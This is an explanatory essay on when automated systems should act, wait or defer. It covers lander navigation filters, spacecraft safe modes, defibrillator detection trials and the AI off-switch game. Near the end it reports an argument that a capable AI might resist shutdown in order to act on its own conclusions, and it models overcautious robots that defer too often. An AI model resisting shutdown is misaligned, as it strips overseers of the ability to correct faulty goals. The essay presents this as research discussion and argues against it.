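Navigation software usually relies on a Kalman filter, the same tool that many crowd robots use to predict where people will walk. The filter predicts the next reading, compares it with the actual one, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. It also keeps track of two variances (squared standard deviations): P for the error in its prediction and R for the noise in the sensor. It rejects a reading if

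**|measured − predicted| > k × √(P + R)**

where k is the number of standard deviations the designer will tolerate, often 3. If the errors follow a bell curve and both variances are right, a limit of 3 rejects only about 0.3% of good readings.

*Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), gives the general form of this rule for several measurements at once. The filter calculates rᵀW⁻¹r and compares it with a limit from the chi-square distribution. Here r is the list of differences between measured and predicted values, and W is their expected covariance. For a single measurement, this is the rule above with both sides squared.

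Suppose the predicted altitude is 8,000 metres with a standard deviation of 100 metres, and the rangefinder's noise has a standard deviation of 20 metres. The combined standard deviation is √(100² + 20²), or 102 metres, so the limit of three standard deviations is 306 metres. The filter accepts a reading of 8,200 metres. After the lander crosses the rim, the rangefinder reads 11,000 metres, which is 29 standard deviations from the prediction, so the filter rejects it.

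The filter moves its estimate toward an accepted reading by P / (P + R) of the gap between them, which is 96% here. If it had accepted the 11,000-metre reading, its estimate would have jumped to about 10,885 metres, removing nearly all the error. But a false reading of 11,000 metres would have moved the estimate just as far, which is why designers include the test.

### Why the error persists

The next reading is also about 3,000 metres from the prediction, so the filter rejects it too. The filter can recover by itself only if P grows enough to bring the readings back within the limit. P grows while the filter accepts no measurements, at a rate that depends on how much error the designer assumed in the lander's estimated speed.

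| Assumed error in vertical speed (standard deviation) | Time until the filter accepts a 3,000-metre gap |
|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 2.8 hours |
| 1 m/s | 17 minutes |
| 5 m/s | 3.3 minutes |

The descent was supposed to last about an hour. If a designer had assumed the inertial sensors were accurate to within 0.1 m/s, the filter would have had no chance of recovering in time. If the software permanently excludes the altitude sensor after the first large gap between its reading and the filter's estimate, even rapid growth in P, the estimated error variance, won't help, because the software never tests the sensor's readings again.

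The size of the gap between the reading and the prediction does not affect P. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Fault Detection, Integrity, and HMI* explains that the filter calculates the expected spread from its own model, and that this spread stays the same when something goes wrong. In the Academy's example, a sensor's error slowly grows, and the fixed spread helps the fault stand out soon. But when the prediction is wrong, the same calculation makes a working sensor look faulty.

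A gap of 29 standard deviations shows that either the reading or the prediction is wrong, but not which. The standard test always treats the reading as the error. Doubting one source of information therefore means trusting another, which also needs checking. After ispace's software rejected the rangefinder, it continued the landing using the inertial estimate alone, without treating the altitude as more uncertain or looking for a way to resolve the disagreement.

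Filters can also become overconfident well before they reject anything. Carpenter and D'Souza describe "filter smugness", in which the filter ignores an uncertain quantity and so makes P too small. For a lander, that quantity can be the height of the terrain. If the designer had given the predicted height above ground a standard deviation of 1,500 metres near the rim, the limit would have been about 4,500 metres, and the filter would have accepted the reading and moved its estimate almost all the way to it. It would also have accepted any sensor fault smaller than that limit, so it makes sense to widen the limit only where the map shows a cliff.

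Rejecting readings can add to the overconfidence. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the gaps that pass the test have a smaller spread than the full set, even when the filter's model is perfect. For a normal distribution, a limit of 3 standard deviations lowers the variance by 2.7%, and a limit of 2 lowers it by 23%. An engineer who estimates sensor noise from accepted readings alone will set R too low, which tightens the next limit further. Nothing suggests that this happened to ispace's lander, where a three-kilometre gap would have failed any ordinary limit.

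### Letting rejected readings back in

One remedy is to start using a sensor again when its rejected readings keep agreeing with one another. The standard test judges each reading separately, so evidence never accumulates, much as the Tempe car's software lost Herzberg's tracking history each time it changed her label. Suppose a broken sensor is initially 100 times as likely as a three-kilometre error in the prediction, and has only a one-in-ten chance of producing a reading that fits the lander's motion since the previous one. After two such readings, the two explanations are equally likely. After four, an error in the prediction is 100 times as likely as a broken sensor.

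Checking that repeated readings are consistent can catch a sensor that fails erratically, but not one that has developed a constant three-kilometre offset. A second sensor could expose the offset, especially if it is of a different type, such as a radar altimeter. If both sensors show the jump at the rim, the prediction is probably wrong, but the software has good reason to doubt a sensor that shows the jump alone.

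For a filter that has started rejecting measurements because its uncertainty is too small, Carpenter and D'Souza also recommend having operators increase the uncertainty without changing the estimate. In the example, raising the standard deviation from 100 to 1,100 metres would widen the limit to about 3,300 metres, and the next reading would correct the altitude. The handbook recommends giving operators three settings for each type of measurement: apply the test, always reject, or always accept. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) adds a backup trajectory that measurements never alter, so the filter can restart from it.

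Radio signals take about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so the delay alone would not have ruled out help from Earth. But operators would have had to recognise the error, and the lander would have needed a command for overriding the test.

The estimated altitude was zero but the lander had not touched anything, which was also a sign of the error that required no altimeter. A simple rule could make the lander start using the rangefinder again if touchdown does not happen within a few seconds of the expected time. By then, though, the lander might not have had enough fuel left to descend another five kilometres safely.

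### Mission 2: a sensor that really did fail

ispace's second lander, RESILIENCE, crashed on 6 June 2025, and this time the rangefinder was at fault. According to Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*, the sensor gave no altitude until the lander was less than half a mile (800 metres) up, although its designers expected it to work from about two miles. The lander could not slow down in time. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that contact ended 193 metres above the surface, with the lander moving at 42 m/s. To stop in that distance, its engines would have had to push with nearly four times its weight on the Moon.

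ispace (2025) confirmed a hardware anomaly in the rangefinder and ruled out the guidance software, the propulsion system and the power supply. It found no sign that anyone had installed the sensor at the wrong angle, or that the lander had tilted abnormally. The likeliest explanations were that the rangefinder had deteriorated during the flight or had never performed as well as ispace expected. It was a different model from the one on Mission 1, which was no longer available, according to jatan.space.

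A more lenient rejection test would have helped Mission 1 but not Mission 2, which had no valid readings to accept until it was too late. An independent second altimeter might have saved either lander. Mission 2 was also a poor test of whether ispace had fixed the software, because the rangefinder produced few readings that the software could have wrongly rejected. After the second crash, ispace said it would reconsider its choice of landing sensors, expand testing and bring in outside experts. It expected the new sensors and tests to add as much as 1.5 billion yen (about $10 million) to the cost of its next two missions.

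### When a spacecraft must not stop

Neither lander could have paused in mid-descent to wait for instructions. Most spacecraft can do this for most of their flight by entering *safe mode*. When the craft detects a serious fault, it cancels its planned activities, turns off non-essential equipment, points itself to maintain power and communication, and waits for instructions from Earth. *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, says the craft should typically be able to stay in this state for two weeks.

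Waiting usually does little harm in space because a coasting craft stays on course. The Juno probe entered safe mode as it swung past Earth in 2013, and Lakdawalla (2013) reported that this had no effect on its path to Jupiter. During an orbit insertion, however, the craft has to fire its engine at the right time to be captured by the gravity of the body it is approaching, and if it waits, it flies past. Under JPL's guide, completing such a critical event takes priority over the safety of the spacecraft, which is the reverse of the usual order.

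NASA's LADEE probe, which studied the Moon's thin atmosphere, had to make such a burn in October 2013. In Cannon, Berg and colleagues, in *LADEE Preparations for Contingency Operations for the Lunar Orbit Insertion Maneuver*, the team set out what each delay would cost:

| Delay in starting the burn | Effect on the mission |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Still meets most science objectives |
| 10 minutes | Meets many objectives but falls short of full success |
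| 15 minutes | Meets only the minimum objectives |
| More than 20 minutes | Not viable |

LADEE's normal response to a fault would have delayed or prevented the burn, so the team set the software to report most faults to the operators instead of responding automatically. The control system normally abandoned a burn if the craft pointed more than 10 degrees off target. The team raised this limit to 180 degrees, the largest error possible, so that a pointing error could no longer stop the burn. They also set the software to ignore the inertial unit's own fault warnings and use the navigation filter to check whether the unit's data were valid.

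The team adjusted some safeguards instead of switching them all off. They set the computer to restart if the program that estimated the craft's orientation stopped responding, because a burn in an unknown direction would be useless. Normally, the computer would only have reported the problem. They also changed the start-up commands so that a restarted computer would turn the craft to the right angle for the burn instead of entering safe mode.

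Operators could monitor five signals to tell whether the engine was firing properly, and would intervene only if at least four indicated a failure. Suppose each signal has a 1% chance of a false warning and a 95% chance of detecting a real failure, independently of the others. Acting on any one signal would give a false alarm 4.9% of the time. Requiring four reduces that to about one in 20 million and still detects 98% of real failures. The benefit would be much smaller if one electrical fault could affect several signals at once.

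In the end, LADEE entered orbit without a fault, so nobody found out how well the contingency plans would have worked.

In December 1998, software on the NEAR spacecraft shut down the engine a fraction of a second into a burn on the way to the asteroid Eros and put the craft into safe mode. The software was set to abort if sideways acceleration exceeded 0.10 m/s². Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues (1999), in *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998*, found that the normal jolt of the engine starting had probably exceeded 0.15 m/s². The software averaged only four readings, covering 0.04 seconds, before comparing them with the limit. The review board concluded that the software should have ignored the accelerometers during the jolt, or at least used a higher limit or averaged over a longer time.

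The fallback then did more damage than the false alarm. A command was missing from the abort instructions, and the craft began to tumble. It lost contact with Earth for 27 hours and used 29 kilograms of fuel. NEAR reached Eros 13 months late. The board thought that if the command had been included, the team could probably have used one of the backup burns and entered orbit in January 1999 as planned. Before the burn, the team had simulated a successful firing on the replica of the spacecraft's computers, but not an abort. When they simulated aborts later, the missing command caused trouble every time.

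In February 2000, NEAR went into safe mode again and missed another burn. By then it was approaching Eros at only 43 mph, and according to SpaceRef's *Rescheduled Rendezvous Burn to Keep NEAR on Course*, the team rescheduled the burn for the next day.

New Horizons, which flew past Pluto in July 2015, had a middle option between halting observations for days and ignoring a fault. Ten days before the flyby, its main computer overloaded and the craft entered safe mode, which halted observations for about four days. During the flyby, a fault would instead have made the computer restart and rejoin its timetable after about seven minutes. Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, reports that the team scheduled each of the most important observations twice, at least seven minutes apart, so that one restart could not make them miss both.

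## Implanted defibrillators: trials of waiting longer before treatment

NEAR's software might not have shut down a working engine if it had monitored the data for longer. Doctors who program implanted defibrillators must also choose how long the device should monitor the heart before it acts. Unlike the builders of test cars and spacecraft, they have randomised trials that compared deaths under different settings. Longer waits did at least as well as the short ones doctors used to prefer, and in the best-known trial fewer patients died with the longer wait.

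### What the device has to decide

An *implantable cardioverter-defibrillator* (ICD) monitors the heartbeat and treats dangerous rhythms without human approval, often while the patient is unconscious. A surgeon at Johns Hopkins Hospital implanted the first one in a 57-year-old woman in 1980 (Leong, Arnold and Whinnett, 2024, *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*). Those early devices weighed 280 grams, detected only the deadliest rhythm and had no adjustable settings.

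That rhythm is *ventricular fibrillation*, in which the heart's main pumping chambers, the ventricles, quiver chaotically and stop moving blood. The patient collapses within seconds and will usually die without a shock. *Ventricular tachycardia* is a fast but more orderly rhythm in the same chambers. It can turn into fibrillation or make the patient faint, but it can also stop by itself, almost unnoticed. Other fast rhythms start in the upper chambers or come from exercise, and the device should not treat them.

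The ICD measures the time between beats and sorts rhythms into zones by speed. In each zone, it waits for a set time or a set number of fast beats before treating the rhythm. A common setting requires 30 of the last 40 beats to be fast, which takes at least nine seconds at 200 beats per minute. In the slower zones, the device may also check whether the rhythm began suddenly and whether it is regular, to screen out rhythms that start in the upper chambers. It then delivers a burst of rapid pacing to interrupt the rhythm, or charges for a few seconds and gives a shock.

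A late shock can lead to a fall, brain damage or death. A needless one is painful and frightening, and *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* warns that it can also set off a dangerous rhythm. Because delay can be fatal and a needless shock mostly causes pain, the threshold rule for a single decision seems to favour treating at once. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, doctors long believed they had to program quick detection and low rate thresholds to prevent sudden death.

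### The MADIT-RIT trial

MADIT-RIT, which reported its results in 2012, tested that belief. Researchers randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three groups, according to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy*. All the patients had weakened hearts, but none had ever had a dangerous ventricular rhythm, so their ICDs were for *primary prevention*. Boston Scientific, which made the devices, funded the trial.

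| Heart rate (beats per minute) | Conventional (514 patients) | High-rate (500 patients) | Delayed (486 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | Treat after 2.5 s | Monitor only | Treat after 60 s |
| 200–249 | Treat after 1 s | Treat after 2.5 s | Treat after 12 s |
| 250 or more | Treat after 1 s | Treat after 2.5 s | Treat after 2.5 s |

The trial called a treatment "inappropriate" if the rhythm did not come from the ventricles, which makes it a false alarm. An "appropriate" treatment was for a rhythm that did come from them, whether or not it would have stopped by itself. Over an average of 1.4 years, the groups fared as follows:

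| Patients who had at least one | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Inappropriate shock | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Appropriate shock | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Fainting episode | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| **Died** | **6.6%** | **3.2%** | **4.3%** |

A *hazard ratio* compares how quickly events occur in two groups. For a first inappropriate treatment, the ratio relative to the conventional group was 0.21 in the high-rate group and 0.24 in the delayed group, so the rate in both was less than a quarter of the conventional rate. Nearly all the reduction was in pacing rather than shocks. Fainting, an obvious sign of treating too late, was no more common with the longer waits.

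The hazard ratio for death was 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.85) in the high-rate group and 0.56 (0.30 to 1.02) in the delayed group. The second interval just includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not conclusively show that the 60-second and 12-second delays save lives.

The clearest evidence of lives saved therefore comes from the group whose devices did not treat rhythms below 200 beats per minute. The two strategies are more alike than they sound, because a device that only monitors a rhythm waits, with no time limit, for it to speed up or stop. Above 200, the high-rate devices also waited 1.5 seconds longer than the conventional ones before treating.

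The percentages correspond to 34 deaths in the conventional group, 16 in the high-rate group and 21 in the delayed group. Cardiovascular Business' *AHA* reports that the researchers called for more work because these numbers are small. A halving of deaths may well be an overestimate, but the drop in needless treatment is much too large to be due to chance.

### Other trials of longer detection

*State of the art of ICD programming* (Mastenbroek, Pedersen and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier study, PREPARE, that had similar results. Its 700 primary-prevention patients had devices set to a threshold of 182 beats per minute, with 30 fast beats out of 40 required before treatment. In the first year, 9% of them received a shock, compared with 17% of 689 patients from two earlier trials that had not fixed the settings. PREPARE wasn't randomised, and it also changed how the devices used pacing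 and screened out harmless rhythms, so its results don't show how much of the reduction in shocks came from waiting.

ADVANCE III tested the effect of the wait alone by randomly assigning patients to detection after 18 of 24 fast beats or after 30 of 40. At 200 beats per minute, detection takes at least 5.4 seconds in the first group and 9 in the second. The longer wait cut the rate of treatment by 37%, according to *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026). Deaths and fainting did not differ significantly between the groups.

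People who have already survived a dangerous rhythm are more likely to have another, so a long wait might be riskier for them. *Extended detection time to reduce shocks is safe* reports a randomised trial in these *secondary-prevention* patients. In both groups, 96% of patients did not faint. With longer detection, the devices treated 0.44 episodes they classed as fibrillation per patient per year, compared with 1.48 in the other group. After two years, 7.7% of the patients with longer detection had died, compared with 12% of the others. The adjusted hazard ratio was 0.60, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.061).

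The meta-analysis *Impact of prolonged implantable cardioverter-defibrillator arrhythmia detection times on outcomes* pooled four studies, with nearly 5,000 patients and 305 deaths. Physician's Weekly reports that longer detection times significantly reduced deaths and both appropriate and inappropriate shocks. Leong and colleagues also conclude in their review that delaying treatment lowered mortality without increasing fainting. Pooling makes chance a less likely explanation, though there are few trials to pool.

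### Why waiting helped

Many of the rhythms stopped by themselves. In MADIT-RIT, the share of patients who received an appropriate treatment fell from 22% to 9% or less, but fainting and deaths did not increase. Most of the ventricular rhythms that the conventional devices treated must therefore have been ones that patients could have got through without treatment. In an earlier trial, PainFREE Rx II, 34% of fast tachycardias in the group assigned to shocks ended while the device was still charging, which took a median of 3.3 seconds.

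Wearable defibrillators provide more direct evidence because they let a conscious patient hold off a shock by pressing buttons. In a European registry that De Sensi and colleagues describe, 22 patients did this a total of 47 times. In 24 of those episodes, the patients were well enough to press the buttons during sustained ventricular tachycardia.

In the cases of the car and the lander, waiting used up the time available to prevent harm. Here it can also remove the need to act. One more moment of waiting is worthwhile if

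(chance that the rhythm stops during the wait) × (harm of a needless treatment) > (extra harm expected from treating later)

When a tachycardia has a 34% chance of stopping in the next 3.3 seconds, waiting that long makes sense if the expected harm from the delay is less than about a third of the harm of a treatment. Fibrillation rarely stops by itself, so the main reason to wait is to confirm that the signal is fibrillation and not, for example, electrical noise from a broken wire.

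The treatment can also do damage, but it is hard to establish how much. *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator programming* (Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, 2014) compared death rates among patients in the MADIT-RIT trial. Patients who had received an appropriate shock died at 6.3 times the rate of those who hadn't, and patients who had received inappropriate treatment died at 2.6 times the rate of those who hadn't. Patients who had received only appropriate pacing had no higher risk. But a failing heart produces dangerous rhythms more often and is also more likely to kill the patient, so a shock may be a sign of worsening disease rather than a cause of death.

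Other findings support that caution. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* cites a study in which repeated shocks triggered by atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder of the heart's upper chambers, were associated with a worse outlook, while shocks caused by a faulty wire were not. If the electricity itself did most of the harm, the reason for the shock should matter less. A 2012 meta-analysis, *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator shock prevention does not reduce mortality*, found no compelling evidence that the drugs, surgical procedures and programming then used to prevent shocks improved survival.

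Shocks can't explain the whole MADIT-RIT result either. The high-rate group had 18 fewer deaths than the conventional group, but only about ten fewer patients had an inappropriate shock, and appropriate shocks were equally common. Even if every avoided shock would have been fatal, part of the difference in deaths would remain unexplained. Needless pacing may be more harmful than it seems, or chance may have exaggerated the difference.

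### Ten patients whose devices did not treat them in time

Longer waits and higher thresholds can also make an ICD miss fibrillation altogether. *Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) described ten patients whose ICDs were working normally but failed to treat ventricular fibrillation in time. All ten were living at home or otherwise well enough to walk about, and doctors expected them to survive for more than a year. Five died, four needed an external shock, and one was saved by a shock that the ICD eventually delivered.

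In nine of the ten cases, the fibrillation did not meet the criteria doctors had programmed. This can happen because the electrical signal in fibrillation varies in strength from moment to moment. A device that has just adjusted to a strong signal may miss several weak ones and so measure a heart rate much lower than the real one.

In 2015, four international heart-rhythm societies recommended that doctors set the slowest treated rate for primary-prevention patients between 185 and 200 beats per minute, whichever company made the device. The trials behind that advice had each used one company's ICDs, and the companies' devices count beats differently. Boston Scientific's devices can detect fibrillation when up to 40% of the counted beats are slower than the threshold, and they had done well with a threshold of 200. Medtronic's allow only 25%, and their trials had used thresholds of 182 to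 188. Setting a Medtronic device to 200 therefore combined a high threshold with a strict counter, which no trial had tested. One patient with this setting died after a tachycardia hovered around the threshold for much of 46 minutes and then became fibrillation. The device would have detected the tachycardia if the threshold had been 182.

Another patient had a St. Jude Medical device that detected his fibrillation and charged for a shock. It then missed some weak signals, counted five intervals as slow, classified the rhythm as normal and cancelled the shock. The last of the five intervals lasted 332 milliseconds, and the patient's cut-off was 315 milliseconds, which was within the recommended range. With the cut-off of 333 milliseconds (180 beats per minute) used in St. Jude's trial, that interval would not have counted as slow and the device would have delivered the shock. Paramedics restarted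 his heart 13 minutes after he collapsed, but he died of brain damage.

Some counters also restart from zero, much as Uber's software did when it relabelled Elaine Herzberg. In its tachycardia zone, Medtronic's device requires an unbroken run of fast beats. Suppose the heart fibrillates at 300 beats per minute and the device misreads one beat in five as slow, at random. A rule requiring 30 fast beats out of 40 is met within seconds, because on average 32 of every 40 count as fast. A rule requiring 32 in a row takes an average of 21 minutes to meet. An 87-year-old man whose device used a 32-beat run in that zone died after missed signals repeatedly reset the count.

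A Biotronik device withheld treatment from a patient in fibrillation because of a test for harmless rhythms. The device measured the fibrillation at 217 beats per minute, and at that rate it classified irregular rhythms, which include fibrillation, as coming from the upper chambers of the heart. Like the rule that rejected the lander's altitude reading, the test worked as designed, but its assumption was wrong in this situation.

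Doctors had tested eight of the ten devices at implantation, and all eight had detected fibrillation reliably, with delays of no more than a second. One successful test is evidently a poor guide to how well a device will detect a weaker or more variable signal years later.

### How often do devices miss fibrillation?

Ten cases can show that a failure is possible and how it happens, but not how common it is. Thøgersen and colleagues included every case they knew of that met their criteria, but they had no count of all the patients who had the same settings and came to no harm. At two of the hospitals, 47 ICD patients died during the study period, and five of them (11%) had untreated fibrillation despite recommended settings. That percentage is a share of deaths, so it doesn't measure the risk to each living patient.

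The trials and similar studies of longer waits or higher thresholds reported no deaths from untreated ventricular rhythms among 6,414 patients. If the studies caught every such death, the true risk over the study period is very likely below about one in 2,100. But a missed rhythm is found only if someone reads the device's memory after the patient dies, and *When ICDs Do Not Deliver* says that hospitals rarely do this.

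That review describes a later analysis of another trial, MADIT-CRT, which had 1,820 patients. Researchers read the devices of 24 patients who had died suddenly, and six of the devices had recorded an unsatisfactory response. Four of the six had failed to shock, and in the other two pacing had set off the fatal rhythm. Neither kind of mistake would have been discovered without the recordings.

At Barts Heart Centre in London, an internal review in 2020 found no missed ventricular rhythms in 849 patients over an average of 20 months. Staff later discovered six patients who had died without the shocks they needed. These six were 29% of the 21 patients whose devices staff had read after death, but the clinic looks after more than 4,000 people with implanted defibrillators. Neither six in 21 nor six in 4,000 gives the real risk, because staff read only some devices, often by chance, and a dying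 heart can also go into fibrillation after something else has caused the death.

Reports to the US Food and Drug Administration of untreated rhythms in patients with normally functioning ICDs rose faster than the number of implants between 2019 and 2023. ICDs with newer settings may be missing more of these rhythms, or doctors may have become more alert to the problem.

The societies that wrote the 2015 advice revised their settings for each manufacturer to reduce such failures, but they kept the general approach. In *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020) point out that patients who avoid a needless treatment never know it, while a failure to treat leaves a detailed record. They argue that randomised trials and large registries should therefore count for more than individual cases. This argument is good for settings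 that trials have tested, but weaker for the combinations Thøgersen and colleagues criticised, which the societies had extrapolated from one company's devices to another's.

Khan, Jahagirdar and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of generic ICD programming on clinical outcomes*, looked for harm from that extrapolation among 1,003 patients at King's College Hospital in London. In 2013, the hospital had introduced the same high thresholds and long detection times for every manufacturer's devices. Among primary-prevention patients, 91.5% of those with the new settings received no treatment from their device, compared with 73.6% of those with the old settings, and fainting and deaths did not rise significantly. However, the study compared patients from different years, and a thousand patients are too few to rule out a rare fatal interaction.

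A second check on the signal could catch some of the misses without shortening the wait for everyone. *Utility of using far‐field R‐wave signals* (Okubo, Matsuzaki and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm from the manufacturer Abbott that also measures the heart's electrical activity from further away. If the close-up signal is too weak for the device to count properly, the more distant signal can still trigger treatment.

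Many devices still act sooner than the guidelines recommend. In *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming*, Saleh, Arnold and colleagues examined 1,815 devices implanted in Europe for primary prevention between 2018 and 2022. Of these, 68.7% did not follow the recommended restrictions on treatment, and about a third could treat rhythms of 180 beats per minute or less. For these patients, needless treatment is probably a more common problem than a threshold set too high.

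### Matching the wait to the danger

In MADIT-RIT, the delayed group's settings shortened the wait from 60 seconds to 12 and then to 2.5 as the heart rate rose. Similarly, the evidence boundaries move closer together as a deadline approaches. Measuring the wait in beats also shortens it at higher heart rates, because 30 beats take nine seconds at 200 beats per minute and six at 300. Uber's software, by contrast, added a wait only in emergencies.

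Heart rate is an imperfect measure of danger, though, because some patients tolerate 190 beats per minute while others collapse. In seven of the eight cases where Thøgersen and colleagues could identify the first rhythm, an untreated tachycardia preceded the fibrillation. A patient with a known slow tachycardia therefore needs a lower threshold than the trials used for primary prevention, as the guidelines recommend.

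Deaths from all causes are a useful outcome in trials of a longer delay because they include the harm from both needless treatment and missed fibrillation. Counting only needless treatments would favour a device that never acted, and counting only missed fibrillation would favour one that treated almost everything. But deaths are rare enough that even with 1,500 patients, the benefit of the 60-second delay remained uncertain. A result from one manufacturer's device also may not hold for another that counts beats differently, so Thøgersen and colleagues advise doctors to use the settings tested on each company's own devices, even where the guidelines allow a higher threshold.

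## Machines that ask a person before acting

*Deferral* means passing a decision to a person, or asking for confirmation, before acting. A wearable defibrillator lets a conscious patient call off a shock, a household robot may ask which bowl to heat, and a coding agent may ask whether a customer can combine two discounts. Deferral gives the machine facts that its sensors can't supply, such as what the person wants, but it takes time, and the person may be busy or wrong.

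### What an answer is worth

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, built a simple model of this choice. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. U may be negative, and the robot knows only how probable each value is. It has three options:

- act at once, which is worth E[U], the average of U over its possible values
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
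- propose the action and wait for the person, who knows U, to allow it or switch the robot off

If the robot decides alone, the best it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0. If a rational person decides, the result is U whenever U is positive and 0 otherwise, which averages E[max(U, 0)]. The difference is the value of asking:

**gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)**

The gain from asking can't be negative, because the person's choice is at least as good as "always act" and "never act" for every value of U. When E[U] is positive, the robot would otherwise have acted, so the gain equals the average harm from the bad actions that the person blocks. The gain is zero if the robot already knows whether the action is good or bad.

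*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's designers. An assistant program may book an expensive hotel whose value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the program asks, the user says yes 60% of the time and then gains an average of 30, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking adds almost nothing.

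In the original off-switch game, the robot gets an answer instantly and loses nothing by asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) notes that the main results depend on these assumptions, as Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022. If delay causes a loss, the robot should ask only when the gain from asking is larger than that loss.

Suppose U follows a normal distribution with a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain is then

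σ × φ(μ/σ) − μ × Φ(−μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. If the mean and standard deviation are both 1, the gain is 0.242 − 0.159, or about 0.08. A robot that overstates the standard deviation as 2 calculates 0.704 − 0.309, or about 0.40. The table shows what happens if the wait costs 0.2.

| | Calibrated robot | Robot that overstates its uncertainty |
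|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation it assumes | 1 | 2 |
| Gain it expects from asking | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Expected gain minus the cost of delay | −0.12 | 0.20 |
| Decision | Acts | Asks |
| True average result, compared with acting | 0 | −0.12 |

The overcautious robot loses 0.12 on average, even though it calculates that it will gain. If each second of waiting reduces the expected gain by 0.01, an answer is worth waiting for up to about 8 seconds, but this robot would wait up to 40. Understating uncertainty is also harmful. A robot that assumed a standard deviation of 0.5 would expect to gain only 0.004 from asking, so it would act without asking even when the wait reduced the gain by just 0.05 and asking was worthwhile.

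### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. They model a more reliable person, who often chooses wrongly when little is at stake but rarely when a lot is.

Asking a person may not help even if their judgement is fairly good. In the worked example, with a mean and standard deviation of 1, the gain from asking falls to zero if the person judges actions worth +1 or −1 correctly 88% of the time. With a less reliable person, asking does harm even if the answer is instant. The robot that overstates the standard deviation as 2 would keep asking until the person's accuracy fell to 62%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of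 beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested how much uncertainty is useful, in a version of their model where the robot gets a noisy signal of what the person wants. The robot did best when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. A robot that knows nothing about what the person wants can't pick a sensible action to propose.

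### Objections to the off-switch game

Neth objects that the robot may misunderstand the answer. In the hotel example with values from −10 to 90, suppose the program mishears one answer in 50. If it always obeys the answer it hears, asking is worth 39.7, slightly less than booking without asking. A program that maximises expected value would book even after hearing "no", because the user was so likely to want the hotel in the first place that booking would still be worth 2.8 on average. Neth adds that a machine designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes may choose not to ask, since the answer could mislead it.

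Garber and colleagues object that the machine may know things the person doesn't. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its deletion code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
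| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 (nothing deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by approving only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The pair does best, averaging 1.75, when the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, since a mistake with the old code does little harm but one with the new code could crash the computer.

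Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises a more fundamental objection. A capable AI might do better by staying on, learning all it can about people's values, and then acting on its conclusions without deferring to them. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. Resisting would be harmless if the AI's conclusions were right, but people want an off switch in case those conclusions are wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that a shutdown button should work even if the designers made serious mistakes in the system's goals or starting beliefs.

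This objection is about whether a machine accepts a command to stop, not whether it asks before acting. A robot can act immediately and still stop when told to. The gain formula is useful for deciding when to ask, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to obey an off switch, because a faulty machine may put the wrong numbers into it.

### Robots That Ask For Help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, took a different approach. The designer chooses a success rate, and the robot asks as often as it needs to in order to reach it. One of their instructions was "place the bowl in the microwave", when there was a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The robot used a language model to plan, and the model's confidence scores were not calibrated. The researchers used *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that works even with inaccurate scores:

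1. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses among the letters, and the software records the probability it gives to each.
3. The researchers have already done this for 400 practice scenarios with known answers. For a success rate of 85%, they find a cutoff that the correct option's probability reached in at least 85% of those scenarios. They set it slightly more strictly to allow for an unrepresentative practice set.
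4. In a new scenario, the software keeps every option whose probability reaches the cutoff. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person.

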